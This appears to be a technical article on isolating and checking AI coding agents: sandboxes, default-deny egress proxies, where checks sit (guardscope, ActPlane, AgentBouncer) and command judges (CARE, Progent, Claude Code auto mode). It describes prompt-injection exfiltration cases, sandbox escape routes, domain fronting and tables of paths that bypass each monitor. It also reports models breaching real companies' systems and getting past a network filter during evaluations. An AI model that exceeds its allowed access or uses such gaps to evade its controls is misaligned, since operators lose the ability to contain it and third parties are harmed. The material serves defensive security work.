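| Commands can write | The working directory and a temporary one | The workspace, including temporary directories | Listed paths, by default the working directory and `/tmp` |
| Commands can reach | No hosts until someone approves them | No network | No hosts until someone lists or approves them |

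The Claude Code column describes the sandbox once the developer has switched it on. Even then, a test can read the developer's private SSH key, because Anthropic ships no built-in list of credential files to hide. The test can't send the key to an unapproved host, but it can print it, and the harness passes the key to the model as test output. Developers can prevent this by denying reads of the directory that holds the key.

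Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside it can run without approval. That figure measures convenience, not how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped.

Some files inside a writable directory need extra protection. A Git hook, for instance, is a script that Git runs automatically at events such as a commit. If a sandboxed command could edit one, the developer's next commit might run the agent's code with the developer's full rights. Codex therefore keeps `.git` and its own settings directories read-only within the workspace. Claude Code blocks changes to Git hooks, shell start-up files and its own settings.

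The same kind of file can arrive from outside. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, a cloned repository contained a settings file with a hook, and Claude Code ran the hook at startup. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before reading such settings.

Claude Code's sandbox also covers less than its name may suggest. It applies to shell commands, while the tools that read and edit files, the hooks and any local tool servers run outside it. A rule that hides a file from shell commands doesn't hide it from the file-reading tool. Anthropic lists several ways for a shell command to get out as well:

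- If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands with no sandbox at all.
- When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, the user or a second model reviews the retry, and an existing rule that allows the command also approves it.
- Developers can exempt programs that don't work in the sandbox, such as `docker compose`. Claude can then write the file that tells the exempted program what to do.

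Administrators can turn off the retry and make Claude Code refuse to start without the sandbox. To isolate the file tools and hooks too, they have to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox such as OpenShell.

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs in two phases. The setup phase can download dependencies and use secrets. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which by default has no internet access. The model therefore reads any instructions planted in the repository only after the secrets are gone. This suits tasks whose dependencies are known in advance, but works less well when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package.

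Before starting an agent, OpenShell checks that it isn't running as the root user, that it holds no special kernel privileges and that the kernel supports the necessary controls. If the basic Landlock rules can't take effect, it doesn't start the agent. By default, OpenShell may skip a file rule added by the organisation if it can't apply it, and report the problem as a high-severity finding, but administrators can make these rules a hard requirement. Administrators can change the network rules while an agent is working, but they must destroy and recreate the sandbox to change the file rules.

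### Default-deny egress

Egress is network traffic that leaves the agent's environment. Under a default-deny rule, the agent can reach only the destinations that someone has approved. Suppose the agent runs `pip` to install a Python package:

1. `pip` finds the proxy's address in an environment variable and asks the proxy to connect it to `pypi.org`, the public package index.
2. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, looks for that host on its list.
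3. The proxy looks up the host's numerical address and refuses local ones. This protects internal services, including the metadata service from which a cloud machine can often get credentials.
4. If both checks pass, the proxy opens the connection and forwards the traffic. Otherwise `pip` gets an error.

OpenShell also checks which program opened the connection. In an example from NVIDIA, `pip` may reach the package index and the `claude` program may reach GitHub's API, but neither may use the other's host. OpenShell records a hash of each program at first use and refuses connections if the file later changes. However, OpenShell can also approve a connection based on which program started the caller, so a script that `pip` launches while installing a package may get the same access as `pip`.

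A program that ignores the proxy environment variable can't connect, because the sandbox has no other route to the network. In Claude Code, most database clients and plain `ssh` fail this way even when the host is on the allowlist. The usual fix is to exempt the command from the sandbox, but that also removes its file limits, which is a lot of protection to give up for one database connection.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows how egress rules can add protection to a well-trained model. A researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt asked Claude, among ordinary setup steps, to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the transfer in 24 of 25 repetitions. All 25 used the same prompt, so the result isn't a general success rate for such tricks. A model-based check can be the wrong defence here because the instruction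 came from the user and so didn't look unusual. A default-deny proxy would have blocked the address regardless of who gave the instruction.

In a qualitative account, NVIDIA's security testers report that when a company had tight egress rules, they couldn't open a direct connection into the agent's environment. They had to do everything by persuading the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

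The proxy's checks have gaps. By default, Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the host name the program supplies, and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name an approved host and reach a different one, a technique called domain fronting. OpenShell decrypts most traffic by default, using a certificate authority it creates for each sandbox, and requires the host named in the request to match the destination. Codex has an optional proxy that checks whether a host name resolves to a private address, but the name could resolve to a different address a moment later. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk without eliminating it, and recommends a further block at a lower network layer if an attacker may control the name lookup.

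### What an approved domain allows

Claude Cowork needs Anthropic's own service to work, so its proxy allowed traffic to `api.anthropic.com`, which also accepts file uploads. Anthropic has described an attack that used this, which an outside researcher reported to the company. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy forwarded the upload because `api.anthropic.com` was on its list of allowed destinations.

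The sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that it should think of an allowlist more as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations. Approving a host lets the agent use every operation the host offers, through any account whose key the agent can obtain, and in this case the attacker had supplied the key. A credential proxy alone would not have been enough, because it protects the company's secrets and the attack didn't need them.

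Approving a domain carries more risk when the service behind it can be used in more ways. Anthropic names `github.com` as a domain through which data can leave, since anyone can open an account there and receive what an agent sends. Approving a package index lets the agent download and run code written by strangers, so NVIDIA's testers would permit installation only from repositories the organisation has validated. An allowlist that included Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, would have allowed the request that deleted the database.

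The remedy is to approve operations and accounts as well as hosts. For an agent that only needs to read bug reports, a rule could allow read requests to one repository's issues and refuse everything else on the same host. To apply such a rule, the proxy has to decrypt the request and check its method and path. OpenShell does this only if an administrator specifies a protocol to inspect in the host's entry. Otherwise, it allows every method and path on that host.

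Even with the rules in place, OpenShell by default logs violations and forwards the requests anyway. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to learn what the agent needs, then switching to enforcement. This is sensible because a wrong rule can break the agent's work, but the rules give no protection until the team makes the switch.

A request's method and path don't always show what it does. In GraphQL, a common way of building web services, a harmless query and a deletion can have the same method and path and differ only in the request body. OpenShell has a separate mode that reads the body. For non-web traffic, such as database connections, OpenShell can restrict the host, port and program but can't distinguish a query from a deletion, so preventing deletions requires a database account with narrow permissions.

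Operation rules would have helped Cowork only if it never needed to upload files, so Anthropic instead restricted which account Cowork's requests can use. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and rejects any request without the token issued to that machine for that session, including requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic explains that its servers can't make this check because they can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy. A proxy on the user's computer but outside the virtual machine might be able to make the same check without that risk.

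An account limit does nothing about leaks through the right account, such as the private file pasted into a public bug report.

### Testing the boundary

Anthropic found that hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor, which many other organisations use and attack, held up in all its products, but the proxy it had written itself failed in the Cowork attack. Configuration is also specific to each organisation, so nobody else will have tested it.

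Sandbox tests should run in the same environment as the agent's commands. In Claude Code, commands that the developer types usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude run the test commands. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox, and on a Mac it can log what the sandbox blocked. The tests should attempt what the policy forbids, such as reading a hidden key, writing to the home directory, and connecting to an unapproved host both through the proxy and directly. Developers should repeat them after an update or a change of settings, because Claude Code can keep running without its sandbox if a component is missing.

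An isolation boundary can fail without anyone noticing, as happened in Anthropic's own evaluations. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity evaluations. It found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during evaluations that were supposed to run in isolated, fictional environments. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a misconfigured test was one of the causes. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* adds that all three had wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. An agent that believes this has little reason to hold back, so its good behaviour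 can't make up for a missing network block.

The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until the July review. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and six were affected, or about one in 23,500. The runs were not all alike, so the rate is only a rough guide. At that rate, a team could do a thousand runs with an open boundary and still have a 96% chance of seeing no incident, so a lack of incidents is weak evidence that the boundary is closed. Trying to reach the internet directly from inside the test environment would have been a much better check than waiting for a model to find the opening.

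On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter. Testing a filter covers only the routes the testers think of, and Anderson's panel raised the same objection to hired intruders. To allow for such failures, OpenShell blocks the network twice, once through its proxy and again in the container or virtual machine around the agent. An agent that gets past one block still faces the other, and the operator can learn from an alert on the outer block that the inner one has failed.

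## Where checks sit and which actions they see

OpenShell's two network blocks can catch different failures because they sit in different places. Like any check on an agent, each can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it sits, using the information available there.

### One file read from three positions

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) compare what a check can inspect at different points, using the example of an agent reading the file `/data/r.txt`.

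A network gateway is a proxy between the harness and its tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to the agent. If the harness sends the read to a tool server over HTTP, the gateway receives the full request, including the tool's name (`read_file`), the path and the headers. A check in the harness also receives the tool's name and the path, along with session context such as which turn of the conversation led to the call. A check in the kernel receives only the `openat` system call, with the path, the calling process and its parent, but no tool name or information about the task.

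Network requests have lost even more detail by the time they reach the kernel. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both appear there as a connection to an IP address on port 443, because encryption hides the rest. At that level, the PocketOS deletion would have looked like any other request to Railway.

The kernel handles file reads that the harness and gateway miss. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and familiar shell commands such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. When `pytest` runs such a script, the harness can check only the command `pytest`, and a gateway receives nothing. The Anthropic sandbox still limits the script.

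*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "semantic gap" for the mismatch between the level at which people state a policy and the level at which the system has to enforce it. Ordinary computers handle this gap in layers. The operating system restricts which files a browser may write, and the browser decides which cookies each website gets. An agent turns a plain-English request into commands with no such layers in between.

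### Fifteen paths and eight placements

To find out how much each position covers, Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and work out what would happen on each. An action counts as *checked* if it crosses the control's position, and as *bypassed* if it takes effect without crossing any control or block. It counts as *prevented* if something other than the policy stops it, such as a filter that blocks all direct connections. Some outcomes depend on the setup of the particular system. For three of the placements, the analysis gives these results:

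| Path | Plain gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that changes only the harness's memory | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| Code in the harness process that opens files or connections directly | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Program that the harness starts and waits for | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Program that keeps running after its tool call ends | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
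| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request to a local helper service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a tool server through a pipe | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a tool server over another local channel | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that calls a tool server itself | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
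| Delegation to a sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler or system service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Harness acting on the model's text without a tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

The plain gateway checks one path, the harness's permissions check covers five, and the kernel position checks 13 unconditionally. Five paths cross a check only at the kernel: direct operations by code in the harness process, local helper services, jobs handed to a scheduler, programs that outlive their tool call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Even the kernel may miss the scheduled jobs, because a system service outside the agent's processes runs them later.

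These categories are broad, and the list has not been shown to be complete. Toyoda and colleagues drew it up in discussion with two AI models, which proposed paths and reviewed each other's suggestions. One example also fits poorly. Claude Code checks its built-in Read, Write and Edit tools against its permission rules, but Toyoda and colleagues cite them as direct operations, which the table says bypass harness permissions. A tool whose code opens additional files not named in the tool call fits the category better.

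The full analysis covers eight placements, including a deployment with no control. A placement here means the position of the check plus any routing and blocking around it, so three of the eight are versions of the same gateway.

| Placement | Paths checked | Paths prevented | What the check can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | The full request |
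| The same, with direct network traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | The full request |
| The same, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 | The full request |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | 0 | Tool name, arguments and session, plus the full request |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | The values of a tool's arguments |
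| Kernel | 13 | 0 | System calls, with paths, addresses and process history |

Checks that cover more actions receive less information about each one. A gateway receives the whole request but covers only one path, while a kernel control covers nearly everything but receives the least about each action, mixed with activity from programs unrelated to the agent. When Toyoda and colleagues sorted existing products by placement, gateways formed the largest group, which is understandable because a gateway is easier to install than a kernel control, which has to run on the same machine as the agent. But an organisation that buys a gateway for a coding agent gets no check on shell commands unless they also go through a tool server behind the gateway.

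### What the runs confirmed

Toyoda and colleagues tested the analysis by running a fixed set of 15 actions at each placement. No language model took part. They replayed the same actions through Pi, an existing agent harness, so that every run was identical, and each run went through these steps:

1. The test program sets up the control and has it refuse one action that its policy forbids. A control that has started but isn't yet working would otherwise look as if the agent had bypassed it.
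2. The harness carries out the 15 actions while the control records its decisions.
3. Tracee, a separate sensor, records what the kernel actually does.
4. The test program compares the two records. A refusal counts only if the kernel record confirms that the action didn't take effect.

The fourth step matters because a control's own log can't reveal the actions it missed.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, and the other eight were file writes, process launches, direct network connections and attempts to read credentials. The plain gateway recorded decisions only for tool calls over HTTP. Blocking direct traffic prevented both network actions, and routing local servers through the gateway extended its coverage to tool calls made through pipes. The harness's permissions and the in-process policy engine covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. Adding a gateway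 to the harness's permissions didn't change that. The plain gateway gave the same results with a second harness, OpenClaw, so they don't seem specific to Pi.

According to the analysis, harness permissions check a program that the harness starts. That entry applies when the harness starts the program to carry out a tool call, which it can inspect first. The process launches in the test apparently came from code already running inside the harness process, so there was no tool call to inspect. Toyoda and colleagues say their actions exercised four paths: direct operations, direct network connections, tool calls over HTTP, and tool calls through pipes. Programs started by a tool call aren't among the four, so the runs neither confirm nor refute the entry.

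In any case, the entry is generous for an agent with a shell, because it treats a program's operations as checked if the harness checked the call that started the program and waited for it to finish. A harness that approves `pytest` is therefore counted as having checked every file that `pytest` opens, although it received no information about which files those were. The same applies to command verifiers that check the text of a command before it runs.

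In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well checks on tool calls catch rule violations. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects, such as a requirement to run the tests before committing code. For each rule, an AI agent wrote three sequences of actions that broke it and two that obeyed it. Some violations happened directly in a tool call, while others happened inside a script or behind a harmless-looking command. Three checks at the level of tool calls, one of them a language model, caught between 34% and 40% of all violations and almost none of those behind harmless-looking commands.

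### ActPlane and the limits of its hooks

ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues built, enforces such rules in the Linux kernel. It uses eBPF, a kernel feature that runs small, verified programs at hooks, which are points in the kernel's work such as opening a file, starting a program or making a connection. Monitoring tools such as *AgentSight* (2025) and Falco observe from the same position, but ActPlane can also intervene.

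An agent or an administrator writes a rule in a small language, and ActPlane compiles it into a table that the kernel can check. To enforce "run the tests before committing", ActPlane records when source files change and when the test command succeeds. It kills any `git commit` if the tests haven't succeeded since the last edit, whether the agent typed the commit or a script made it. The agent may add rules while it works, but it can't weaken the ones loaded before it started.

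In the test with 38 rules, ActPlane caught 77% of violations, about twice as many as the checks on tool calls. It intervened wrongly in 18 of 76 sequences that obeyed the rules, compared with 24 to 28 for the others. Those sequences deliberately resembled violations, so ordinary work would not produce a false-positive rate of 24%. Overly broad rules caused nearly all of these errors. ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by about 2% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

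The kernel also lacks context that many policies depend on. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 projects and found 1,127 policies that concerned observable actions on the system. Almost three-quarters of them required knowledge of the project or the task, such as which command runs "the full test suite". Someone has to supply that knowledge before the kernel can enforce these policies, and ActPlane leaves much of this to the agent. ActPlane can also give context back to the agent. When it explained which rule the agent had broken, the agent went on to comply after 98% of detections, compared with 31% when it gave a bare refusal.

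In the guardscope runs, ActPlane did much worse than the analysis of its position suggests. Of the 15 actions, it checked and allowed six, checked and denied one, and missed eight. Toyoda and colleagues report that the missed actions included all seven tool calls, although in their table they list the kernel position as checking tool calls over HTTP and through pipes.

This is because the table describes what a control in the kernel could check if it had a hook for every channel, whereas ActPlane checks only events that reach the hooks it has. Zheng and colleagues claim no more than that. The eighth miss was a message sent over UDP, a simple network protocol, through an already documented gap in the hooks. So a buyer can't tell much about a product's coverage from the label "kernel-level" without knowing which hooks it installs.

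Zheng and colleagues found the same kind of gap in a separate safety test. Of 106 tasks in which an agent without controls did something unsafe, ActPlane stopped 78, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were already safe. Some of the 28 failures involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane isn't designed to evaluate. In others, the agent changed a database or uploaded a file inside a separate service. ActPlane had a suitable rule for these cases but no hook that could observe the effect.

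Another weakness is that some controls act too late. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, and there it ran in what they call tracepoint mode. In ActPlane's design, tracepoints let it observe an operation and then kill the process, but blocking the operation beforehand requires a different kernel interface. The only denial in the run was a newly launched program that ActPlane killed as it started. That may well be soon enough to stop a program, but killing a process afterwards can't prevent a deletion that a single system call completes. Joos and Pradel tested AgentSentinel, another control that reacts after the event. In one test, a malicious tool checked a code change as advertised but also silently deleted a system file. AgentSentinel flagged the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone.

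"Checked" means only that an action crossed the check. The check may still have made the wrong decision or applied a badly written policy, so these results don't measure how well any of the controls protects an agent. A gateway that approves every request would get the same coverage score as one with excellent rules. The guardscope runs exercised only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table rests on analysis alone.

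### Combining coverage with meaning

Kernel and harness checks complement each other in principle, since the harness can check the in-memory tools that the kernel misses. In the tests, the harness's permissions checked the seven tool calls and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, for a total of 14 out of 15. Gateway deployments with direct traffic blocked prevented the remaining action, the UDP message, along with other network actions. However, Toyoda and colleagues ran these controls separately, so the total is only an indication of what a combined deployment would do.

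Adding a gateway to the harness's permissions gives the check more detail, because it can compare the request that leaves the harness with the session that led to it. According to Toyoda and colleagues, the gateway does not extend the check to any new paths. That holds for their runs and for the five paths that only the kernel covers, but their table is inconsistent about two others: tools that call a tool server themselves, and requests other than tool calls. The table lists both as checkable by a plain gateway in some setups, but as bypassed when the same gateway stands in front of a harness with permissions. A gateway that can check these paths alone should still be able to check them in the combination, so adding one might cover both paths in a suitable setup.

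A check in the harness and a check in the kernel can each lack information that the other has. The harness approves `pytest` without a list of the files it will open, and the kernel check then judges each file access without the reason `pytest` is running. Joos and Pradel combine the two in AgentBouncer. The harness sends AgentBouncer the start of each tool call, the user's task and the model's stated reason for the call. The kernel then holds each relevant system call until AgentBouncer decides on it. Fixed rules settle routine cases, such as loading a shared library, and a language model judges most of the rest. The model may allow a change to `.bashrc` when the user asked for a new search path, but refuse the same change when the task was to update a README. For web traffic, AgentBouncer adds a decrypting proxy, which recovers the address and content that the kernel can't supply.

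AgentBouncer reduced the success rate of 340 test attacks from 99.4% without any control to 10.6%. It caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail and added an average of 47 seconds to a task. This is good evidence that the missing context matters, but even a check that covers almost every system call can still rely on a model for the hard decisions.

*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes joining the two levels earlier. A check on the tool call works out which system calls the tool should need and installs that list in the kernel before the tool starts. The tool then can't make system calls outside the list, even if its code is malicious. This would work better for a tool with one narrow job than for a shell command such as `make test`, whose effects depend on the Makefile.

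A check on tool calls can also refuse calls it can't interpret. *Cordon* (2026) checks calls as the harness passes them on, before any file changes or data leaves. It rejects calls whose effects can't be described, or records them as violations. If applied strictly to a shell, this rule would reject or flag a large share of ordinary work, including `make test`.

When a team can't check a path, its remaining option is to block it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes what happens when developers forget to connect a tool to the harness's check. Without a kernel block, the tool acts unchecked and nobody notices. If the kernel blocks all non-local network traffic, the tool's request to an outside service fails with an error, and the developers discover the missing connection. The two kernel blocks tested in the paper work only on Linux. On other systems, the design relies on careful placement of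 the check and a program that searches the code for unconnected tools.

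## Judging a command before it runs

Even when every command is checked, something has to decide which ones to allow. Claude Code and Codex divide that decision among fixed rules, a second language model and the user. All three act as gates, so a command doesn't start until it has been allowed. Describing a gate's accuracy requires both its recall, the share of harmful commands it stops, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless commands it stops.

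### Allowlists and denylists

A denylist blocks the commands on it and allows the rest. An allowlist permits only the commands on it, and the harness refuses any other command or asks a person. In his Help Net Security interview, Thakker accepts a short denylist as a first step, but he would give a coding agent an allowlist because the agent "will always find the command you didn't think to forbid". His allowlist includes the project's build, test, lint and format tools, read-only Git commands, and edits inside the repository. The agent must ask before running anything else.

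Claude Code supports both kinds of list. According to Anthropic, a rule such as `Bash(npm test *)` matches the text of a command, with `*` standing for any text. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the rules that make it ask the user, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A team that denies `aws *` therefore can't make an exception for `aws s3 ls`. If a command joins several parts with `&&`, a semicolon or a pipe, it runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed, and a single denied part blocks the whole command.

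Text matching is easy to get wrong. A rule that denies `git push *` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. A rule that allows `curl http://github.com/ *` doesn't match the same request with `https`, or with an option before the address. The developer gets an unnecessary prompt when an allow rule fails to match, but a deny rule failing to match is much worse because the command may run. Anthropic says a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and isn't a security boundary around the program.

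Course slides from UT Austin describe such deny patterns as "guardrails against accidents". They are still useful, since an agent making an honest mistake has no reason to write the command in an unusual way. But many accidents don't match any pattern on the list. For example, a rule against `rm` would not have stopped the web request that deleted PocketOS's database.

An allow rule is dangerous when it is too broad. Some developers run project commands through a tool called `devbox`, and a rule that allows `devbox run *` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`. Anthropic recommends writing a separate rule, such as `devbox run npm test`, for each inner command.

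### Policies over a tool's arguments

A single allowlist for every task has to permit whatever any task might need. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) instead uses a separate policy for each task, with rules about both the tools and their arguments. A rule might let the agent send Slack messages only to `alice`. Progent checks each call against these rules without using a model. It applies the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

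A model writes the policy based on the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more about the task. Planted text could influence those changes, so Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows. A policy that would allow any new call needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, makes the comparison.

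In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes to allow the tools for reading email and posting to Slack, and this expansion needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, which is `alice`. The model proposes to limit posts to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically.
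4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt. If the planted text also persuades the model to propose such a rule, the proposal is an expansion and needs approval.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. For the 1.0% result, however, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low success rate reflects how well the model wrote the policies. With only the initial policy, the success rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

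*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only the calls the task needs.

This scheme works poorly for a shell. AgentDojo's tools have separate arguments, such as the recipient and the amount, so a rule can restrict each one. A shell tool has only one important argument, the text of the whole command. Progent can match that text against a pattern, but this has the same problems as a list of text rules.

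### Parsing the command

A check that searches for the text `rm -rf` will block `grep "rm -rf" notes.txt`, which only searches a file, and miss `rm -r -f build`, which deletes a directory. A parser avoids both errors by splitting the command roughly as the shell would, into programs, options, file names and operators, so the check can distinguish a program from a search term. Claude Code does some of this when it splits compound commands and removes wrappers such as `timeout`, and in manual mode it asks the user about commands it can't fully parse.

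Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, take the approach further with a checker built for shell commands. CARE handles each command in six steps, without running any of it:

1. **Normalise.** CARE rewrites the command in a standard form. It removes wrappers such as `bash -c`, decodes simple encodings and fills in variables.
2. **Parse.** It builds a tree of the command and scores the riskiest structure in it. Sending output straight into an interpreter such as `bash` scores 1.0, and an ordinary pipe scores 0.05. If the parser fails and the command contains high-risk words, CARE denies it.
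3. **Score the meaning.** CARE looks up the program in a list of about 250 names, sorted into classes. Programs that only read, such as `ls`, score 0, and destructive ones score 1. Certain options and targets raise the score.
4. **Score the paths.** The score depends on the location and on whether the command reads or writes there. Reading `/etc/os-release` scores 0.10, while writing to `/etc/profile` scores 0.70. Any access to a private key scores at least 0.85.
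5. **Match known patterns.** CARE compares the command with 139 rules, most of them from public catalogues of attack techniques. Rules from better-established catalogues count for more.
6. **Combine and decide.** CARE adds the four scores, with weights of 0.3 each for meaning, paths and patterns and 0.1 for structure. It allows a total below 0.15 and denies a total of 0.35 or more. It refers totals in between to a language model, unless one strong piece of evidence, such as access to a private key, already justifies a denial.

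Liu and colleagues give a harmless example, `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`, which copies a finished build to another server. Their harmful example puts `rm`, `-rf` and `/var/log/*` into separate variables, then uses `eval` to join them and run the result. CARE normalises this to the real command, `rm -rf /var/log/*`, which deletes the system's logs.

| | Weight | Copying the build | Deleting the logs |
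|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Meaning | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Paths | 0.3 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Known patterns | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Weighted total | | 0.345 | 0.975 |
| Decision | | Refer to the model, which allows it | Deny |

The copy scores 0.12 for its meaning, because `rsync` sends data over the network, and 0.225 because it matches a rule about transfers between machines. That puts it just below the threshold for denial. CARE then asks a model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, for a one-word answer, and the model replies that the command is safe. The deletion is so far above the threshold that CARE never asks. (CARE's published list of path scores gives 0.70 for writing to `/var/log`, not 1.00, but the total would still be 0.885.)

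Neither CARE nor its model receives the user's request, so the scores would have been the same if a planted instruction had told the agent to copy the build to `gpu01`.

### How CARE performed

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe, after tuning its thresholds on other commands. They also tested a list of 22 text patterns, a general model acting as judge, and Granite Guardian, a small safety model from IBM.

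| Check | Recall | False-positive rate | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 17.3% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| CARE without its model | 75.9% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.91% | 2.3 ms |
| General model as judge | 67.3% | 11.3% | 46 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17 ms |

CARE stopped 167 of the dangerous commands and blocked three of the safe ones. Granite Guardian stopped 14 more dangerous commands but blocked almost half of the safe ones. In a separate trial of 300 ordinary tasks, with up to five turns each, Granite Guardian refused 529 commands and CARE refused four. The agent completed 65% of the tasks under CARE, the same as with no check, and 49% under Granite Guardian.

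These comparisons are weak evidence about models in general. The general judge was the same Qwen model that CARE consults, but it was given only the command and allowed a one-word answer. Granite Guardian was designed to check content, not shell commands. The text patterns were also a weak baseline, because CARE has far more rules and a list of programs. When Liu and colleagues removed the structural analysis from CARE, recall fell by less than three points. It fell to 42% without the scores for meaning and to 53% without the path scores. Most of CARE's advantage therefore comes from its information about programs and paths.

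CARE's model halved the false positives but had no effect on recall. All 53 dangerous commands that CARE missed scored below 0.15, so CARE allowed them without consulting the model. Lowering that threshold to 0.10 raised recall to 96.8% in the version without the model, but also raised the false-positive rate to 23.1%. The weights suggest that unfamiliar programs caused the jump in false positives. A program that isn't on CARE's list gets 0.35 for meaning, which gives a total of 0.105 if nothing else about the command looks risky. That is above 0.10 but below the default threshold of 0.15, so by default CARE lets the command run, whereas an allowlist would stop it.

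Recall also depended on the kind of harm. CARE caught 92% of the commands that targeted credentials but only 63% of those that reached outside the workspace, the largest group. It did worse on other collections, where its false-positive rate was 8% to 13%, partly because some harmless commands contained alarming words. On published exploit code, the reported scores imply that CARE caught about 54% of the dangerous commands, while the 22 text patterns caught about 70% with fewer false positives.

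In one test, CARE was less safe with its model than without it. Liu and colleagues had Qwen write 600 commands in response to harmful requests and ran them in a sandbox, where 75% succeeded without any check. CARE without its model reduced that to 37%, but adding the model raised it to 53% because the model allowed commands that the fixed rules had flagged. CARE was using the same Qwen model that had written the commands, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this made it more lenient. An organisation can reduce that risk by using different models for the agent and the judge.

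CARE scores each command without any record of earlier ones. An agent might download a file, make it executable and run it in three separate commands, none of which scores high enough to be stopped. CARE also has only the text of the command, so it can't evaluate what `make test` will do.

### Claude Code's auto mode

A model that receives the user's request can try to judge whether an action is part of the task. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier makes this judgement in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026, when the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6.

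Some actions skip the classifier. Claude Code allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, which the developer can inspect and undo through version control. It also allows actions that match the user's own allow rules. However, it ignores rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one that covers every `python` command, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from review. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

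It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic withholds two other parts of the conversation:

- **The agent's explanations.** An agent might claim that the user had already approved an action, and a classifier that read the claim might believe it.
- **The results of tools.** Planted instructions usually arrive this way. If a file tells the agent to post its secret keys to a website, the classifier never reads the file, but it does receive the command that posts the keys, and it can tell that the user didn't ask for that.

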